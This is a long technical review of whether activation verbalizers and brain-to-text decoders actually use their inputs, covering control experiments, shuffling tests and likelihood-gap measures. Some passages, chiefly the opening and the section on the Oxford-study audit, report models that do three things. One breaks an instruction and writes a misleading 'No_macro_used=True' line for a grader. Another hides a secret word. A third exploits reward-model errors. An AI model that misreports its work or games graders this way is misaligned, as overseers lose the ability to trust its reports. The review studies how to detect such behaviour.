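A model's activations may represent something that it never writes. In one training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros but used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's own output mentioned neither a grader nor an intent to mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use the descriptions to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so.

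Auditors can rely on such descriptions only to the extent that they come from the activations. Suppose the target reads "My name is Maria Silva", and the verbalizer answers "Brazil" when asked for her country. It may simply be guessing from its prior, as a model that ignored the activation would. It may have recovered the name from the activation and worked out the country itself, in which case the activation served as a roundabout copy of a prompt that the researcher already had. Or the target may have learned where this Maria Silva comes from, and the verbalizer read that fact from the activation. Different experiments separate these explanations:

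| Experiment | If the verbalizer guesses | If it recovers the text | If it reads the target's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the activation for an unrelated one | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Give an ordinary copy of the model the text instead | The text works better | The text works about as well | The text works worse |
| Teach the target facts that the verbalizer lacks | No better than guessing | No better than guessing | Better than guessing |
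| Teach the verbalizer facts that the target lacks | No better than guessing | Better than guessing | No better than guessing |

### The text works as well as the activations

Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Ministral, two models with 8 billion parameters, each as both target and verbalizer. They asked six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. For comparison, they gave the same model the original text and the question, with no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. These are the average accuracies:

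| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had one attempt per layer of the verbalizer and only one had to be right. Its scores were also unstable. Running the same evaluation in a different order raised its average for Llama from 0.38 to 0.49.

The averages give each kind of question equal weight, although one has 36 examples and another 1,344. If every example counted equally, LIT would score 71% to the text's 66% on Llama, and 66% to its 69% on Ministral. LIT's lead on Llama comes from the questions about athletes and may only reflect its training in giving short answers, since an ordinary model can use up its 20 tokens before it answers. The comparison therefore shows that these questions are a poor test of whether LIT learns anything from the target beyond the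 text, but it doesn't prove that LIT learns nothing more.

It also doesn't show that LIT ignores its input. LIT's verbalizer never received the text, yet on Llama it named the right currency 79% of the time. It could hardly have done so without learning from the activations which country the text was about.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to explain such scores. They trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct the original text from the activations at layer 15. It did so almost perfectly when given the activations of all tokens (BLEU score 95.46). With a single token's activation, the best score was 13.34, and the reconstructions often kept the structure of the text but changed the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

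Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of Llama the questions and the text reconstructed from all tokens. Its average accuracy was 0.64, the same as LIT's. Recovering the text is enough to match LIT's average, though LIT's verbalizer may work differently. Li and colleagues state that inversion always does better when both methods use a single layer, but in their own results LIT was more accurate on athletes' sports (0.83 against 0.76) and positions (0.68 against 0.58).

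### Facts that only one of the models knows

To separate the target's knowledge from the text, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people who each have a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They trained the target on biographies and interviews of these people, then questioned a verbalizer that had not been trained on those texts. In the original version, the attributes suit the names, so a model can guess them from the names. A shuffled version reassigns the attributes, and a fantasy version uses made-up names and attributes.

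| Accuracy on the person's country | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT scored at most 8% on any attribute in the shuffled version, without which its 72% would look like excellent decoding. Patchscopes reached 24% on sports and 27% on board games in the shuffled version. Li and colleagues attribute these scores to Patchscopes making many attempts at questions with few likely answers.

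The zeros in the fantasy version are weaker evidence, because a verbalizer that reads activations well might still fail to produce a made-up word it has never seen. The shuffled version avoids this problem by using ordinary words. When Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer activations from the shuffled target, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. It seems to have recovered the name and supplied the stereotype from its own knowledge.

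They next trained both the verbalizer and the target on an extended fantasy dataset, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT scored 24% and Patchscopes 35%. The target's knowledge made no visible difference, since LIT scored 27% and Patchscopes 37% when only the verbalizer knew these people.

Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer should score zero when the target has not learned the facts. But with so few possible answers, guessing would score around 10% or more, so part of the 27% and 37% may come from guessing rather than recovered names. Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the activations of a target that had learned the facts. It averaged only 25%, so those activations may have held little readable information about the facts for the verbalizers to find.

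### Secrets that are not in the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the shuffled test. They trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, then applied them to copies that had learned facts about 100 invented people. The prompt contained only "My name is" and a name. On the openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%.

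Neither the prompt nor the oracle's weights contained the facts, so any accuracy above guessing must come from the target. But the 5% is an imperfect estimate of the accuracy of guessing, because training in short, definite answers could also make an oracle a better guesser. Running the same oracles on the original models, which had no knowledge of these people, would give a better estimate. Karvonen and colleagues add that their targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no questions. So the facts may not be firmly encoded in the activations.

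The oracle's results on secret words are harder to attribute to guessing. In the *Taboo* test, 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle had never before received activations from a model with a secret. This is good evidence that verbalizers can sometimes read information that only the target model has.

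The oracle was still wrong about four times out of five, and its answers came with no measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement among twenty sampled answers gives a well-calibrated estimate of confidence on the secret-word task. This estimate needs tuning on a few known secrets, because a verbalizer that always gives the same default answer would also produce high agreement.

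Success with implanted secrets may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that arose naturally. For instance, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min", but almost never did so when they were renamed "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether such an edit would change the target model's behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with a tool that reads activations.

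Neither activation oracles nor natural language autoencoders improved predictions of which edits mattered. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma 3, both lowered the chance of ranking an edit that mattered above one that didn't, by at most 1.2 percentage points. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted secret stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt, while the cause of a natural behaviour is an ordinary part of the prompt.

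### Separating reading from answering

When a verbalizer answers a question directly, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the verbalizer misread the activation or reasoned badly afterwards. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, separate these two steps. Their method, AVPO, first trains an *inverter* to reconstruct the source text from the activation of its last token, without being given a question. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone.

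During training, the inverter writes eight candidate reconstructions for each activation. Preference training then makes the better candidates more probable and the worse ones less probable. Candidates are ranked by how well they can be used to answer questions about the source's gist and details, and by whether they contain the right names and numbers.

On activations from Llama 3.1, this raised accuracy on questions about the gist to 62.5%. The best earlier method, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), scored 45.4%. It trains an adapter to convert one model's activations into input for another. But the inverter's reconstructions also became more repetitive. The share in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 36.6%. Almost no two inputs produced the same reconstruction, so the inverter was not producing one stock text for every input.

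Qwen3-32B judged both the candidates in training and the answers in this test, which could favour AVPO. But AVPO also did better when GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the methods had identified the intent of harmful requests (77%, against at most 66% for the other methods).

On summaries of medical notes, AVPO invented a patient's name 10% of the time, compared with 87% to 99% for three verbalizers that answer questions directly. It gave the correct name only 3% of the time, compared with 1% to 9% for the verbalizers. It identified the patient's sex 70% of the time, the same as the answering model scored with no text. The inverter scored 96% before the preference training, so the activation contained this information and the training made the inverter worse at reporting it.

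AVPO lets researchers inspect the reading step, but it doesn't address Li and colleagues' main concern. Its training rewards agreement with the source text, so the ideal output is a copy of the prompt, and revealing a secret word that exists only in the target model's weights would earn no reward.

### Invented details and the reconstruction test

Natural language autoencoders receive no question that could suggest an answer, but their descriptions still contain made-up details. One described a text about Korean historical records as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about specifics, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of several tokens. They therefore advise against trusting individual details.

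In their Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased under the standard training recipe for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. A richer training signal slowed the increase.

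Reconstruction only weakly distinguishes true claims from false ones, even though a false claim should lead the reconstructor to the wrong activation. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was noisy. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this more directly by comparing how well different descriptions reconstructed the same activation. A true description always did better than descriptions of other activations. Against fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims made false, it did better only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

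Changing one token of a description turned the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true activation, so the effect of one false detail is easy to lose in the existing error. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also found that reconstruction can depend on the wording of a false claim. For example, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" could help reconstruction by pointing towards Korean history, even though the text never mentions the Sillok.

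In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by adding a reward for claims that another model judged true during a short final phase of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

They also found that Qwen3-8B answered some questions more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the document itself. The questions asked for the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, and the result held for almost every wording. The model may infer more from a text than it uses when answering questions about it directly. Alternatively, the verbalizer may have recovered phrases from the document and worked out details such as the period itself. Training another copy of Qwen to describe documents directly, with similar rewards,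 would help to distinguish these explanations.

A result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, from invented documents about an Oxford study, to exploit errors in the models that score answers during training. Auditing agents with an autoencoder could discover this behavior without access to the target's training data, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. The autoencoder's own training texts never mentioned the study, but its verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered Haiku. The verbalizer had therefore already learned about the study, just as Li and colleagues' verbalizer had learned the same biographies as its target, and it may have named the study without reading it from the activations.

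An auditor may not mind which copy of the model the secret comes from. The activations also seem to have contributed, because descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer included particular habits of the target but not the scoring errors as a general phenomenon. The activation can thus affect whether the verbalizer's description includes the study, even if the details come from the verbalizer's weights.

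## What do tests that replace or shuffle the input show?

Researchers can test whether a conditional text generator uses its input by changing the input, keeping everything else the same, and scoring the output again. For example, they can give a verbalizer an unrelated activation. The results are easy to misread, because a replacement can be so unusual that the model fails, or so similar to the original that it still contains information about the text the model should generate.

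### Noise at testing only

The quickest noise control is to replace a trained model's test inputs with random numbers while keeping the model's weights, the references and the scoring the same. If the score doesn't fall, it did not depend on the content of the test inputs.

A fall in the score is weak evidence that the model reads its input, though people often treat it as proof. Suppose the town captioner writes "A red bus waits outside the town hall" for every photograph, and its decoder works only while the encoder's vectors stay within their usual range. Random pixels push the vectors out of that range, and the caption turns into word fragments. The score falls sharply even though the captioner never distinguished one photograph from another. SemKey's jumbled output on noise could have the same cause, so it doesn't establish that SemKey reads its input.

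Researchers can give the replacement noise the same mean and variance as real inputs, which makes it less unusual. But the noise still lacks the patterns that real recordings have across sensors and over time, and a model can fail when those patterns are missing.

### Noise at both training and testing

This control requires training a second model with the same architecture, pretrained decoder and labels, but with noise in place of real inputs at every stage. Its score is a prior-only baseline as long as the noise contains no clue to the text. The noise should also be new at every training step, so that the model can't memorise which noise belongs to which sentence.

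In most of Jo and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained on real inputs does no better than this baseline. Such a result gives no evidence that the inputs contributed to the model's score, though they may still contain usable information. If the model does better than the baseline, the inputs helped, but perhaps only by identifying who was reading.

Researchers can also train the second model on real recordings paired with the wrong texts, which keeps the inputs realistic. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues, 2026) did this with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of 13 people who listened to two short poems or imagined them. For the listeners, the decoder identified the right word 14.17% of the time. This was about ten times the accuracy of an earlier decoder (1.44%), but only 3.4 times that of a version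 trained and tested on shuffled pairs (4.12%).

### Blank input

A blank input, such as a black image or a recording set to zero, shows what a trained model can do with everything else it receives. In *The Capacity of Thought*, Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, and a few preceding words to predict the next word a person hears. The model picked the right word from 100 candidates 42.86% of the time with the real fMRI and about 43% of the time with the fMRI set to zero.

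The fMRI signal therefore did not measurably improve this score. Suvakovic and colleagues argue that the signal does influence the model but slightly lowers its accuracy. A difference this small could be due to rounding. The reported accuracies are also exact multiples of 1/35, so the test may have had as few as 35 items, too few to detect a small effect in either direction.

When a blank input lowers the score, the size of the drop can exaggerate how much the input adds, because the remaining score can understate what the prior could achieve alone. A model trained with inputs may do worse on blank ones than a model trained without any, which would have learned to make the most of the prior. Using a blank that also occurred in training reduces this problem.

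A score above chance also doesn't necessarily mean that a decoder is using its input. When Maghsoudi and colleagues trained their decoder only to match a language model's vectors, it scored above chance on all-zero recordings by defaulting to frequent words. When they added a second training objective that matched the recordings to the sound of the speech, the score on zeros fell to chance.

### A real input from another item

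Swapping two photographs of the town avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs because it changes only the pairing of input and reference. If the captions fit the wrong photographs as well as the right ones, the score provides no evidence that the model distinguishes between them. A better fit with the right photographs shows that the captions carry some information about them, and the difference can't be due to unfamiliar inputs breaking the model.

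If the model has no other input, researchers can run this shuffled-input control by scoring each existing output against another item's reference. They must rerun a model that also receives a question or the correct preceding words, because those have to stay in place when the input is swapped.

A model can score better on the right pairings by using anything that distinguishes the items, including their topic, their length or the person who was recorded. The usual mistake is to assume that it must have used the content its developers intended.

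### A permutation test

One shuffle may be lucky, so researchers repeat the process many times. Suppose they score the true pairing and then 999 random ones, and 4 of the random pairings do at least as well as the true one. If the outputs had nothing to do with the inputs, the true pairing would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The probability that it lands in the top five is

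$$p = \frac{1+4}{1+999} = 0.005.$$

The added ones count the true pairing. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact under certain conditions, including that the shuffles drawn are distinct. Without the added ones, the result here would be 0.004, and it would be zero if no shuffle did as well as the true pairing. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that many software packages leave them out, which understates p by about one divided by the number of shuffles.

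The label prior can't produce a small p-value by itself, because every shuffle uses the same outputs and references. A model that writes the same sentence for every recording gets the same score in all 1,000 pairings, so its p-value is 1.

A small p-value can accompany a trivial effect. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 recordings, half from film reviews and half from biographies, and writes one stock sentence for each type. Suppose also that an output scores 25 against a reference of the right type and 15 against one of the other type. The true pairing averages 25, while a random pairing averages about 20, rarely more than half a point higher or lower. None of 999 shuffles will reach 25, so p is 0.001, the lowest value possible with that many shuffles, even though the model has extracted only one bit from each recording.

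Shuffling only among texts of the same type exposes a model that recognises only the type. If the model writes the same stock sentence for every film review, every shuffle gives the same score and p rises to 1. Shuffling within each person's recordings likewise prevents a model from scoring well by recognising the person, which matters when different people read different texts. Shuffling among texts of similar length removes the advantage of writing long outputs for long references.

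These restrictions have two drawbacks. A group of three sentences has only six possible orders, so a test needs many groups or large ones. And if a developer wants the model to identify the topic, shuffling within topics cannot test that ability.

A large test set can also produce a small p-value when the difference is tiny. Suppose a model picks the right text out of two 51% of the time. On 1,000 independent recordings, that is less than one standard error (1.6 percentage points) above chance. On 40,000, it is four standard errors above chance, but the model is no more useful. Researchers should therefore report the size of the difference along with the p-value.

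An experiment on silent reading shows how much the choice of shuffle matters. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) recorded EEG from one person who read Sherlock Holmes stories word by word for about 49 hours. Their model ranked candidate words by how well they fitted the EEG, and they counted how often the right word was in the top ten. One version of the model beat a random reassignment of its predictions by 19.8 percentage points. When they exchanged predictions only between words from the same recording run (about 600 consecutive words), 5.9 of those points remained, so that part of the gain came from recognising the passage rather than the word.

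### Editing one fact

A researcher can test whether a captioner uses the colour of a bus by recolouring the bus from red to green and leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. The word "red" should become "green" and the rest of the caption should stay the same. If the caption still says "red", the colour did not determine that word, even if the captioner used the photograph to recognise a bus. Single edits are therefore well suited to detecting captioners that ignore only part of the input. Replacing the whole photograph with one of a dog would change "bus" to "dog", which could hide the fact that "red" never depended on the picture.

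A change in the output doesn't always show that the model read the input correctly. After an object in an image is recoloured, the new caption might name the wrong colour, or the model might be reacting to a smudge left by the editing. SemKey, for example, reacted as strongly to meaningless prompts as to wrong ones. A good test therefore checks for the correct new word and includes irrelevant edits, such as recolouring a litter bin, that should leave the caption unchanged. Passing such a test for colours still doesn't show that the model can count passengers.

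Nobody knows which part of a brain recording to edit in order to change one word. The closest substitute is to record the same person reading or hearing two sentences that differ by one word.

### Noise that keeps the duration

The opposite error is to use a replacement that still contains a clue to the text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who are not the COFETT team, demonstrated this in *What Are We Actually Decoding?* with MEG recordings of people listening to stories. They first tested a model on whole sentences by having it rank possible next tokens. Its first choice was right 90.6% of the time with real MEG and 66.3% of the time with random noise of the same length as each recording. Random choice would have scored 0.8%.

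The noise contained no brain activity, but the model could still use the sentence's duration, because the researchers had padded the recordings to a common length and marked which part was padding. Sentences differ in length, so a precise duration narrows down the possibilities considerably. At 120 measurements a second, for example, recordings of 2 to 10 seconds can have about 960 different lengths.

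When Zhang and colleagues cut the recordings into pieces of equal length, accuracy fell to 5.10% for MEG and 1.53% for noise. The 24-point gap in the first test is therefore a poor estimate of what the brain activity contributed. A model may combine duration with other properties of real recordings, so subtracting the noise score doesn't isolate the contribution of language.

They then used a test that generates no text. The model received three seconds of MEG and had to find the matching three seconds of speech among 1,464 candidates, none of which had appeared in training. It succeeded 44.4% of the time. When they gave the trained model noise instead, it succeeded 0.079% of the time, compared with 0.068% by chance. The 44.4% is good evidence that MEG contains information about speech, because the task required the model to pair each recording with its own speech, and duration and familiar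 sentences could no longer help. The fall to chance with noise would be ambiguous on its own. On an EEG dataset with 388 candidates, the same kind of model scored below 1%.

Scoring can also reintroduce the effect of sentence length. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy to 52.1% by pooling evidence from all the MEG windows of a sentence. When they left out a correction for the number of windows in each candidate sentence, accuracy rose to 71.2%. They treat this as a warning rather than an improvement, because the uncorrected method favoured long sentences.

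They also weakened the input gradually by mixing each MEG window with a real one from elsewhere. The benefit of pooling shrank from 8.6 points to 2.7 when half of the correct window remained, and to about zero when a tenth remained. A mixture of two real recordings is much less unusual than noise, so this steady decline is harder to attribute to the model failing on unusual input.

### Overlapping windows

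The decoder in *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* has a less obvious leak. It takes a three-second window of the recording from the start of each word and processes all the windows of a sentence together. This improved its accuracy by half on average over processing them separately, apparently because the context helped.

Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, found another explanation. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. If the next word starts 0.2 seconds later, its window contains the same signal shifted by 0.2 seconds. A network can recover the shift by sliding one window along the other until they match:

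$$d = \arg\min_{\ell} \sum_{c}\sum_{n} \big(x_i^c[n+\ell] - x_{i+1}^c[n]\big)^2.$$

Here $x_i^c[n]$ is measurement $n$ from sensor $c$ in the window for word $i$, and $d$ is the shift. The interval between two words correlates strongly (0.90) with the length of the first. Length is a clue to a word's identity, since "the", for example, is usually short, and both facts hold even if the signal does not come from a brain.

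To test this, Jayalath and Parker Jones trained five versions of the decoder on data from one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech. Each version had to identify the 50 most frequent words. The scores below give every word equal weight, so chance is 2%.

| Signal | How the network received it | Useful information available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | Overlapping windows, processed together | Brain activity and timing | 22.3% |
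| MEG | Each window processed alone | Brain activity | 9.5% |
| Synthetic | Overlapping windows, processed together | Timing | 22.0% |
| Synthetic | A separate signal for each word, processed together | Neither | 5.8% |
| None | Only the interval to the next word | Timing | 22.9% |

The synthetic signals were smooth random pulses unrelated to the words, regenerated at every training step. With overlapping windows, they did almost as well as MEG, and the intervals alone did slightly better. The 5.8% is above chance, probably because the network could still use the sentence's word count and each word's position.

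Equal scores don't prove that the MEG version used only timing, but other evidence also suggests that it did. Its wrong guesses tended to be words of about the right duration. In the original paper, processing the windows together helped on all nine datasets except the two in which every word stayed on the screen for the same time.

Jayalath and Parker Jones avoided plain random noise as the replacement because it would have given the network few recognisable features to match between windows. A network trained on it might have scored poorly, which could have led researchers to conclude wrongly that the overlap was harmless.

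The same control can also show that a model relies little on a shortcut. Brain2Qwerty decodes what people type from MEG windows aligned with their keystrokes, so the rhythm of typing could have been a shortcut. With synthetic signals, it identified 6.8% of characters, compared with 34.9% for real MEG and 3.45% by chance, so timing explains little of its performance.

More recent systems still process overlapping windows together. The decoder in *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) handles groups of up to 50 windows and ranks the right word in its top ten of fifty candidates 64.12% of the time (chance is 20%). Retraining it on synthetic signals with the same overlap would show how much of that accuracy comes from timing.

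### SimpleB2T

Jayalath and Parker Jones removed the shortcut by processing each window alone. Their method, SimpleB2T, also averages the predictions from several recordings of the same word and combines them with a language model, which favours plausible sentences. They tested it on 100 short requests a patient might make, assembled from separate recordings of words the listener had heard in other contexts. The vocabulary had 92 words, and they gave the decoder the number of words in each sentence.

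SimpleB2T had a word error rate of 65.6% with one recording per word and 36.6% with five. The original decoder, combined with the same language model, had error rates of 77.3% and 79.4%, both worse than the language model alone. The assembled sentences had no overlapping windows, so part of the original decoder's failure could come from losing a cue it had learned to use. But a version retrained without overlap also did no better than processing words separately.

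The controls for five recordings per word show how much the choice of comparison matters:

| Evidence used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| MEG alone | 74.3% |
| Language model and noise | 97.1% |
| Language model and shuffled MEG predictions | 88.3% |
| Language model and MEG | 36.6% |

Replacing the brain input with noise gave much worse results than removing it, because the search gave the brain-based scores as much weight as before even though they now favoured arbitrary words. MEG seems to lower the error rate by 60.5 points compared with noise, but the 37.2-point reduction compared with the language model alone is the better estimate of what the recordings add. The shuffled predictions confirm that the improvement requires the right recording for each word.

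The language model's contribution also depends on its prompt. Telling the model that a patient was making a short request to hospital staff lowered the error rate from 55.2% to 36.6%. These results come from one listener and assume that the start of every word is known, so the method is still far from decoding what a patient wants to say.

### Position in the text

A model can also infer something about a word from its position. In the version of Marquardt and colleagues' EEG decoder that scored 19.8 points, the target for each word was a vector that a language model had computed from the whole text so far. Such vectors drift as a story progresses. The decoder numbered the words in each run, so it could predict part of this drift from those numbers alone.

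To measure the effect, Marquardt and colleagues replaced the EEG with a blank placeholder that the model had already seen in training, where it stood in for unusable recordings. They drew the candidate words from a single run so that recognising the passage could no longer help. Under these conditions, the full model scored 7.8 points above its permutation baseline. Position alone accounted for 2.7 of those points, the EEG for preceding words added 1.9, and the EEG for the current word added 3.1 (the parts sum to 7.7 because of rounding).

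Another version had no access to word order, and its targets depended only on the word itself, so none of the 7.5 points it scored came from position. This is better evidence of reading words from EEG than anything from ZuCo, but Marquardt and colleagues had only one participant and no separate test set, and they reported each model at its best point in training. Some of the signal may also reflect a word's appearance rather than its meaning. They varied the font, size and colour to reduce this, but removing four electrodes near the visual areas still lowered the score within runs by about a third.

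### A strong prior with real evidence

A decoder can depend heavily on a language model and still use its input. Tang and colleagues developed an influential fMRI decoder of this kind in 2023. *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (2024) explains that a language model generates candidate continuations of the text, a second model predicts the brain activity each candidate would cause, and the search keeps the candidates whose predictions best match the recording. Researchers can test such a decoder by randomising the brain-based scores while leaving the language model's candidates unchanged. If the decoder relies on the recording, its text should then match what the person heard no better than chance.

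*Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings* (2024) reports a similar comparison for Chinese. The researchers trained a decoder for each of 20 people on 151 minutes of fMRI and tested it on a new 11-minute article. They compared the results with 200 texts from a language model that used the brain data only to estimate the number of characters. The decoded text was significantly closer to the article than these control texts. Both had the same information about length, so length couldn't explain the difference. The control in *EEGHyena2* similarly gives a language model the first word and the length but no EEG.

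Maghsoudi and colleagues tested whether candidate selection matters in their MEG decoder, which shortlists ten words at each step before a language model helps choose among them. When they replaced the shortlist with ten random words, accuracy fell for both heard and imagined poems, whatever weight they gave the language model. The combined system also beat the language model alone at every weight for heard poems, but only near the best balance between decoder and language model for imagined ones. They had trained the decoder on recordings of other people listening to the same two poems, so none of these results shows that it could decode a new poem.

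## How can one measure how much of the output comes from the input?

A researcher who gives a captioner the wrong photographs and sees BLEU fall by three points knows that the photographs matter, but can't convert three BLEU points into an amount of information. The *likelihood gap* is measured in bits. It compares two models on the same test texts: $p$, which learned from the pairs, and $q$, which learned from the same texts without their inputs. Over $N$ test items, the gap is

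$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i) - \log_2 q(y_i)\big].$$

This estimate of the bits that the input supplies is the same quantity as the cross-mutual information described earlier. Dividing it by the loss of $q$ gives a share, such as the topic's 1 bit in 60. (Methods that attribute a prediction to source and prefix also produce a share, but theirs need not match any effect on the output.)

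Both models receive the correct preceding words while they compute these probabilities. This is only a small problem here, because both get the same help and the gap measures only what the input adds beyond those words. But the gap describes how well a model predicts the reference, and a model with a large gap may still write badly in free-running generation.

### Two test items

Suppose $q$ has learned that 90% of the town's buses are red, and consider only the word for the colour:

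| Photograph | Correct word | Probability from $q$ | Probability from $p$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green bus in daylight | green | 0.1 | 0.8 | +3 bits |
| Red bus at dusk | red | 0.9 | 0.45 | −1 bit |

The average over these two photographs is +1 bit, but only one in ten of the town's buses is green. If every green bus gained 3 bits and every red bus lost 1, the town-wide average would be 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1, or −0.6 bits. The gap would be negative because it measures how much the photographs improve the captioner's predictions. This captioner depends heavily on its photographs, yet it predicts colours worse than a model that has never received one.

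To measure dependence, a researcher can compute the same difference on texts sampled from $p$ instead of the references. Its average is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The average would also be positive for a model whose choice of biography depends on random features of a recording.

The margin of error depends on the number of different texts. The ZuCo data in *EEGHyena2* include 1,195 test recordings but only about a hundred test sentences. If the gap varies between items with a standard deviation of 10 bits, the standard error is 0.3 bits for 1,195 independent items and 1 bit for 100. Two training runs can also differ by about one bit just because one produced a slightly better model of English, so researchers should train both models several times.

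### Usable information

The gap depends on what the models can do as well as on the data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but an ordinary language model can do almost nothing with it. They therefore define information relative to a family of models $\mathcal{V}$:

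$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

The first term is the lowest loss that any model in the family can reach without the input ($\varnothing$), and the second is the lowest with it. The difference equals ordinary mutual information if the family contains every possible function, and is zero if the input and text are independent.

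Xu and colleagues require the family of models to include ones that ignore the input, so usable information can't be negative. A negative gap, like the town's −0.6 bits, means that training did not find the best model in the family. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when the input is processed, for example when someone decrypts the message. A gap of zero for one EEG-to-text architecture therefore does not rule out that a better encoder could make the same recordings usable.

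Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define the single-item version of this measure, shown in the last column of the table above. They fine-tune one model on the pairs and another on the labels with an empty input, then subtract the second model's log-probability for each held-out item's label from the first's. Strongly negative values can reveal faulty data. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, "Cynthia chewed." scored −3.5 bits because it was labelled "ungrammatical", which the researchers judged to be a mistake. In a dataset of brain recordings, such values might come from recordings paired with the wrong sentence.

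Their experiments concern classifiers, and they leave open-ended text to future work because a generator doesn't list a probability for every possible output. But computing the gap requires only the probability of the reference, which a decoder gives as a product of token probabilities. If the decoder is frozen, $q$ also needs trainable parameters, such as one set of vectors shared across all items. Otherwise it can't learn the label prior, and the gap comes out too large.

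Anything else the model receives, such as SemKey's labels or the true first word, must go to both models being compared. One analysis in *EEGHyena2* used 320 test recordings from 47 sentences, which had 27 different first words. Someone with a list of those sentences could identify at least 27 of the 47 from the first word alone.

### Reusing the same model

Giving $p$ a blank input instead of training $q$ in a second run can overstate how much of the output comes from the input, because $p$ was never trained on blank inputs. Suppose the captioner gives "red" a probability of 0.95 for a red bus, but only 0.2 for a black image. The gap appears to be 2.2 bits, but it is less than 0.1 bits when measured against a properly trained $q$, which gives "red" 0.9.

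Removing part of the input at test time can give misleading results. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) studies natural language inference, in which a model receives a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Three models trained on full pairs from MultiNLI, a large dataset for this task, scored 35% when tested without the premises. Always giving the most common label would score the same, and the paper takes this as a sign that the models don't exploit patterns in the hypotheses. But even simple classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone score well over 50% on MultiNLI, so the hypotheses do contain useful patterns. The test could not show whether the models used them when given both sentences.

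Another real input from the test set is no better as a substitute for $q$. Suppose a captioner gives the right colour a probability of 0.99 in clear photographs. Swapping photographs at random raises its average log loss by about 1.2 bits per bus, although a photograph can supply at most 0.47 bits. The figure is too high because it includes the captioner's confident errors when the two colours differ.

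### Hypothesis-only models

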